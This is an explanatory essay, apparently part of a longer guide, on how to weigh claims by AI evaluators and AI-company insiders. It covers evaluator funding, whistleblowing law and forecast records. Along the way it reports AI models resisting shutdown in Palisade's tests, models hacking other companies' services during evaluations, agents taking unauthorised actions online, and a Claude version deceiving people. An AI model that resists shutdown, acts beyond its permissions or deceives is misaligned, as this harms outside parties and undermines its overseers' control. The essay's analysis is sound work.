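In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had taken under 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. It said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but called it limited, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

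| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Salary records and internal messages | Some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations |
| How serious it was | A serious breach | A limited one, which Cathedral overstated |
| Whether Cathedral behaved properly | It followed research standards | It broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws |

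Anthropic's confirmation settles that the break-in happened, because a company preparing to sell shares would not invent one. Its severity remains unsettled, because Cathedral attracts clients if the breach seems serious, while Anthropic could lose them. The two lists of what the agents reached may both be accurate, since a company can truthfully reassure people about its model weights without mentioning its payroll.

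Cathedral's claim about speed also advertises its agents. An outside investigator with both companies' logs could check how long the break-in took and how much of it people directed. The dispute over the rules affects whether Anthropic should pay or sue Cathedral, but not what the agents reached.

### Irregular and the blame for three companies' incidents

Irregular is a firm that tests how well AI models can hack. On 5 August 2026 Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured a test and accidentally given a Meta model internet access, which the model used to break into another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that similar incidents had already happened at Anthropic and OpenAI.

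News accounts disagree about how many of these incidents involved Irregular. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, links the firm to all three companies. The evidence is different for each:

- Meta named Irregular itself, so its case is clear.
- Reuters attributes Anthropic's incidents to configuration errors as well, which fits Ofonagoro's account. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, describes them as break-ins at three organisations during internal evaluations and names Irregular only in Meta's case.
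- OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters, before they attacked Hugging Face. A supplier's configuration error does not explain that.

OpenAI had used Irregular for other tests, so the companies could have a supplier in common even if their incidents had different causes. On this evidence, Irregular's involvement is confirmed for Meta, likely for Anthropic and doubtful for the attack on Hugging Face.

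Meta had a good reason to emphasise its evaluation partner's mistake, because it launched a new coding agent the same week. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) repeats that emphasis and attributes the incident to the mistake. The partner, Irregular, had the opposite interest, but it may hesitate to contradict an AI company in public because it depends on contracts from such companies.

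The configuration error explains how the model got access to the internet, but not why it then broke into a stranger's system or why nobody stopped it. Katie Moussouris told *Fortune* she was surprised that the companies had not been watching their models in real time. She runs a firm that helps companies manage security flaws, so better monitoring could bring her work, but her point holds for any test of a model's hacking ability.

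The behaviour also occurred outside Irregular's tests. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Changing suppliers seems unlikely to solve the problem, though blaming one supplier would suggest that it would.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research reported in May 2025 that some OpenAI models had interfered with a program meant to shut them down. The researchers told each model to allow the shutdown, gave it a series of simple maths problems, and warned it partway through that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 interfered anyway in 7 of 100 runs, and codex-mini in 12. When the researchers left out the instruction, o3 interfered in 79 runs.

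Palisade depends on donations and tries to persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous, so it benefits from finding that a model resists being switched off. But it published the details of the test, which let other people examine the explanation for the model's behaviour.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did so that July in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They pointed out that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Its written reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When they added a sentence making clear that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering with it.

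The researchers work for Google, which benefits when people worry less about AI and whose models Palisade had also tested. This conflict of interest hardly matters here, because anyone could add the same sentence and rerun the test.

Palisade tested clearer instructions in a longer paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They greatly reduced interference with shutdown, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found, but some models still interfered, including o3 and Grok 4. The rate of interference reached 97% in some versions of the test. Models were also less likely to obey when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, where developers set a model's standing rules, even though models are supposed to give those rules priority.

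The behaviour was therefore real, and ambiguous instructions explain much of it but apparently not all. Neither group has shown that a model wants to survive. Palisade's result would matter even if ambiguity explained everything, because people give agents ambiguous instructions every day and still expect to be able to switch the agents off.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, so it depends on donors. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

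Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, publishes more detail about its funding. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that employees of Anthropic gave 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI gave 6%. The donations had no conditions, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce now assesses OpenAI, and it received more than five times as much from employees of OpenAI's main competitor as from OpenAI's own. Many Anthropic employees own shares that would gain value if OpenAI were embarrassed, though a donor there may simply care about safety.

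Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, has received grants and also done paid work for AI companies. Goodfire is a business that studies the inner workings of models. Its investors include Anthropic, which bought a stake in April 2025.

Joe Bak-Coleman, whose research on industry funding covered social media, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up the evaluators. He says staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies.

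The comparison with oil money is fair as far as public trust goes, but it doesn't show which way the evaluators lean. A donor who fears AI will reward frightening findings, and one who also owns part of Anthropic may prefer those findings to be about other companies. Oil companies have no comparable reason to exaggerate the danger of oil. Readers should therefore look for bias in both directions, and particularly for differences in how an evaluator treats competing companies.

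Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client could not audit it. METR deserves credit for declaring these ties, but readers still have to guess how large their effect is, as the experiments on medical declarations showed.

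### Epoch AI's late declaration

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know who was paying. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until o3 was announced, and admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

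Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise, but a verbal promise is hard to check. Readers in December 2024 also did not know about the interest, so they could not allow for it. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, the model scored about 10%. Epoch gave several innocent explanations, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

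The episode is a reason to ask evaluators about their contracts as well as their funding, because an evaluator that has agreed to keep a payment secret cannot give a full and honest answer about who funds it.

### Who may edit, delay or block a report

In September 2026 Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) explains that the companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. A third person pointed out that a trade secret can also be important evidence about a model's risk.

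On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI named four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) gives the company's terms.

| Evaluator | What the company may remove | Who decides on publication |
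|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | METR, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Testing firms that are new to Anthropic | Anything, since Anthropic reviews the report | Anthropic, until the firm has learned how its models work |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Confidential information | The assessor, but OpenAI may request a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there is no veto. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the terms for new firms. A long delay can have much the same effect as a veto because companies replace their models so often.

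The right to remove information is also powerful. METR's first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions, which makes the report less persuasive.

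METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether the removal mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than removing evidence without telling readers, because readers who know that evidence is missing can lower their confidence.

The access also revealed information the public would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but "about 2" would have told readers more. METR was not simply protecting Anthropic, since it published this information.

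Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for its work as an independent evaluator, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs, a requirement Accenture hardly meets.

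### A standard for independence

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company may see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, does have a standard for their independence, AEF-1. It requires that the company under evaluation have no financial or organisational control over the evaluator, and that evaluators publish a conflict-of-interest policy and declare relevant conflicts.

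Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises gaps in the standard. Evaluators must state whether they work for the company "simultaneously", which doesn't cover someone who left last month or has a job offer for next month. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment and could correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman learned about the talks from METR's own report, so METR had declared more than the standard required.

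AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI, AEF-1 would require the stake to be declared but would not disqualify Goodfire. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over the firm.

Medical journals closed the first gap long ago by asking about conflicts from the past three years. AEF-1 could copy that rule and add a question about job offers. METR uses a broader test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is a good one, but METR applies it to itself. A panel with no ties to the industry could apply it instead.

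### Which records are long enough to judge

METR has one of the longest records. It tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, and in 2025 it published reviews of work by OpenAI and Anthropic. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 evaluation after OpenAI's review, and said that none of the removals affected the conclusions.

METR has also published findings that did not fit its concern about rapid progress in AI. In July 2025 it reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, although they had expected to be faster. This is good evidence that METR reports its measurements honestly, but events have not yet shown whether its judgements about catastrophic risk were right.

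Apollo Research has a shorter record, with at least one strong result. It advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people so often, and Anthropic published that advice in its system card. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from many companies since 2023. It neither sells protection nor needs donations, which is an advantage, but it relies on companies for early access, and the UK government wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

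Palisade's two well-known results are on chess and shutdowns. Models did misbehave in both, and critics objected mainly to how Palisade counted or explained the behaviour. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that Palisade's transcripts are more trustworthy than its explanations.

The other records are too short to judge. Gray Swan has run competitions since 2024, but its ranking is days old. Cathedral has one disputed break-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published one round of tests on each other. The evaluators inside the two companies have been there for weeks or months. When someone else reveals an incident at either company, readers can check whether the evaluators had already reported it.

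## Checking the record of employees and former employees

Employees of AI companies see test results, internal messages and unreleased models that outsiders can see only with the company's permission. They also depend on their employer for their pay, and most own part of the company or expect to.

### How shares, contracts and future jobs affect an insider

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest in stages. Employees own the shares only once they vest, and usually lose any unvested shares when they leave. Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million of shares over four years, and the first $500,000 vests after six months. A researcher who resigns before then gets none of the shares, so one who becomes alarmed in the fifth month has a strong reason to say nothing until the first shares vest.

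Vested shares affect what people say after they leave a company. A former employee with shares loses money if a warning lowers the company's value, and gains if the warning raises it by making the product seem more powerful. If the company is private, the former employee may also need its permission to sell the shares.

Contracts can discourage criticism more directly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

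Before that report, readers could not tell whether a former employee who praised OpenAI, or said nothing, was free to criticize it. Readers can now ask former employees of any AI company whether they signed an agreement not to criticize it. A refusal to answer is some evidence that they did, since the agreement may forbid them to say so.

Job prospects can also create conflicts of interest. A researcher who criticises one AI company may find it harder to get hired by another, but a well-known critic can find work with safety organisations, publishers and regulators. People who leave an AI company to start or join another one have an interest in playing down the dangers of AI, so their reassurances deserve less weight.

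### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

Several accounts overstated what he gave up. Forlini wrote that he gave up his Anthropic shares, but none had vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there start to vest after six. TechSpot dates his move to July, which would make his time there even shorter. Alexander wrote that he had likely given up millions of dollars. That may be true of what he would have earned by staying for years, but the size of his grant is not public.

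He still lost a valuable opportunity. By his own account, his first shares would have vested in November, the month Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Mills, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, but he could still gain or lose money through OpenAI. He was, if anything, harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race. That criticism of OpenAI went against his financial interest, unless fear raises the value of every AI company.

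He may gain in other ways. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he was considering independent commentary, or a job with an auditing or transparency organisation if the worst didn't happen. Both kinds of work are easier to get if the public takes his warning seriously.

Some accounts also overstated what he had seen. In the version of Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) that *Fortune* published, the headline described his alarm at what he saw in three years "at the lab", but the story correctly gives three years as his time at both companies together. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. His warning is more unusual because he had helped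 to build the abilities he feared, but testing models for danger was not his job.

Coxon himself claimed less. He told *TIME* that no single breakthrough had made him leave (reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. Queally (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Coxon found the company's safety efforts earnest.

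These statements are hard to reconcile with his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly", unless he meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Stanciuc (2026) reads him roughly this way in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. On that reading, the accusation is about the companies' strategy, and a reader can assess it without knowing anything about Coxon.

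Journalists complained that Coxon's warning lacked evidence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about their practices. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Confidentiality agreements may have kept Coxon from providing these, but readers still cannot credit him with evidence he did not produce. The warning was also not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same.

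Coxon knew first-hand what his colleagues believed. He told ABC News that the big risks came up in conversation around twice a week, wherever in the company one worked. He told *TIME* that, before he left, many colleagues agreed with him about the danger but had resigned themselves to the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

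Two senior colleagues who kept their jobs supported this part of his account. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan is better evidence than his estimate of the chance of extinction. A high estimate of the danger can make a company's technology sound impressive, but it is hard to see how a company preparing to sell shares would benefit from its head of alignment science admitting that it has no plan. He is also in a good position to know whether a plan exists, but nobody is for the chance of extinction. His estimate does not seem to depend on inside information. Nolan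 notes that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the risk from losing control of advanced AI at 10%.

The three men's agreement is good evidence that people at Anthropic are sincerely afraid, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because the three worked at the same company, heard the same arguments and may have joined it because they were already worried. The same applies to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies called for ways to slow down automated AI development. Signing a letter with so many others is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning alone.

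### What a sacrifice proves

A sacrifice is evidence that a person is sincere, but it doesn't show that their claims are accurate. How strong that evidence is depends on what the person could have had instead. A researcher who loses $500,000 but can earn as much elsewhere within a year has risked less than one who loses most of their savings.

Resignations can also distort the public's picture of what employees think. Suppose that of a company's 1,000 employees, 700 put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 200 put it at 15% and 100 put it at 40%. The average is 10.5%. If only the most worried employees resign and speak out, the public hears 40%, about four times the average, even though everyone has been honest.

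This distortion may be small in Coxon's case, because the colleagues he described shared his view of the danger and disagreed mainly about whether to leave. An anonymous survey of everyone at the company would show whether he was right about them.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Kokotajlo had more to lose than Coxon. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign the non-disparagement term, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI withdrew the threat, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

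He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. It needs donors and readers, so he now benefits when its forecasts seem important. His refusal in 2024 is evidence that he was sincere at the time, but it doesn't remove the interests he has acquired since.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he disputed. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AI could match human experts by 2027 and that the companies developing it were failing to protect their secrets from China. He was also starting an investment fund of the same name, which bets on the growth of AI and was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

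The fund gives Aschenbrenner a clear conflict of interest. His essays advertise his judgement to investors, and his holdings gain value if other people come to believe that AI will advance quickly. But he also loses money if progress stalls, so the fund is evidence that he believes his own forecast of rapid progress. It isn't evidence that he believes in the dangers, because no investment pays out after a catastrophe that destroys the market, and an investor who expected rapid progress without a catastrophe might buy the same shares.

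| Person | What he stood to lose by speaking | What he could gain later | When his main forecasts can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Shares he would soon have earned, jobs at AI companies | A career as a commentator or auditor | 2030, for the claim about this decade |
| Kokotajlo | About $2 million in OpenAI shares, which he kept | Donations and influence for his non-profit | Partly now |
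| Aschenbrenner | Goodwill at AI companies, though OpenAI had already dismissed him | Investors and profits for his fund | Partly now, mostly from 2027 |

### Scoring the forecasts

Kokotajlo's longest record comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 essay that described how AI might develop each year up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions.

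| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row adds up the three years. The totals in the original grading, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, do not match its own rows.

The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not review every prediction carefully. Kokotajlo has assessed the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The score would be more reliable if two people who don't know Kokotajlo graded the predictions separately, without being told who made them.

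It is also hard to say how impressive 54% is without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Anyone could have guessed in 2021, for example, that AI models would get larger. A fair comparison would be with another informed forecast from the same time, but few people published anything so detailed.

The errors did not all exaggerate the pace of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, lists some of them. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. A forecaster who only wanted to cause alarm would probably not have predicted the first two so late.

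*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has so far erred the other way, by predicting progress that was too fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, in May 2029. This projection is crude, because the scenario assumes that AI will speed up its own development, and the grading covered only 2025. The project was grading its own predictions, but it had little to gain from finding that they were too fast.

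Aschenbrenner's essays have fewer settled results. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard that shares his essays' title, graded eight major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one, that openly available models would fade, was the only prediction with a final verdict, since those on track could still turn out wrong. The scorecard's writer disclosed that AI had probably written more than 30% of the text, and invited others to check the grades.

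These scores justify taking Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI's abilities more seriously than those of someone with no record. They provide little support for his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, which Alexander puts at about 80%. Forecasting what a model will be able to do is a different task from forecasting whether people will lose control of it, and nobody has a record of forecasting loss of control. Kokotajlo also wrote his 2021 essay before he joined OpenAI, so its successes are evidence of his forecasting skill, not of what employees can learn from inside the company.

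### What corporate fraud shows about employees who speak

Accusations of fraud are easier to check than forecasts about AI, because investigators and courts can examine what happened. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7%.

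In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result of speaking out. Dyck and colleagues found it more surprising that any employees spoke out than that so few did.

Financial rewards affected how many employees reported fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often claim such a reward. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

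The 17% figure is the share of exposed frauds that employees uncovered. The study left out weak cases and could not include frauds that nobody discovered. It shows that employees are an important source of true reports, but measuring how often their accusations are true would require different evidence.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos later studied whether rewards attract worse accusations, using lawsuits under the False Claims Act, in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated the lawsuits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted false claims, those shares should have fallen. A settlement doesn't prove guilt, since companies sometimes pay to end a case, but the evidence does not support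 the idea that paid informants are less accurate.

That result differs from the misleading signal produced by lawyers' reports about isotretinoin because a reward does less harm to accuracy when it depends on somebody else confirming the claim. An informant under the False Claims Act earns nothing unless the government recovers money, and pursuing a weak case takes time and legal fees. A lawyer could send a side-effect report with little effort or expense, whether or not the drug had caused the illness.

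Employees who warn about AI mostly get the less useful kind of reward, such as television interviews and followers, which arrive within days, long before anyone can check a forecast. An employee who reports that a company skipped a required test is much more like the people in the fraud studies, because an investigator can check whether the test was done. Coxon's warning has little in common with the fraud cases, so their record neither supports nor undermines it.

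### Legal protection at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 protects some employees of the largest AI developers from punishment for reporting a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's AI safety rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the employee informed about how they handle the report. A contract cannot take these protections away.

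The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to posts on X or interviews with journalists. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of suspected illegality, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

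The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects people beyond current employees, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But the report has to concern a breach of the rules, and it is unclear how much the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco.

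US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove this protection. It would cover far more of the people who see dangerous behaviour than SB 53 does.

Securities law already protects some whistleblowers. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, its employees have had the federal protection given to staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The SEC can also pay an informant between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a case worth more than $1 million. An employee who could show that Anthropic had lied to investors about a dangerous incident might get both the protection and a reward. Neither would be available to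 an employee who thought the company was being reckless but had described the danger honestly.

Employees and former employees can also testify at public hearings. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the council speaker, Julie Menin, had asked Coxon to testify on 5 October and had urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward. An invitation does not protect anyone from losing their job, so it is likely to attract people who have already left.

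### What employees' silence means

What readers can learn from employees' silence depends on how well those employees are protected. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious danger, and that 50 employees would know about it if it were. The table assumes that the employees decide independently whether to speak and never raise a false alarm.

| Chance that each employee speaks publicly | Chance that at least one does | Belief in the danger if nobody speaks |
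|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, if speaking could cost them their savings | 9.5% | 18% |
| 2%, with no such threat | 64% | 8% |
| 10%, with strong protection | 99.5% | 0.1% |

Under the first set of conditions, a reader can infer almost nothing from silence. Anyone who tried to learn about OpenAI from its former employees before May 2024 was in roughly this position.

The last row is too optimistic for any real company, because employees do not decide independently. They sign the same contracts and see what happens to the first person who speaks out. If Coxon is right that many of his colleagues have accepted the race as inevitable, all 50 could stay silent for that same reason. SB 53 also directs employees towards officials, who will publish only anonymous summaries, so the public may hear nothing specific even when the law works as intended.

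The Medicare breach is a recent example. Several OpenAI employees must have known about it for weeks before the Australian government told the public, and none seems to have spoken publicly in that time.
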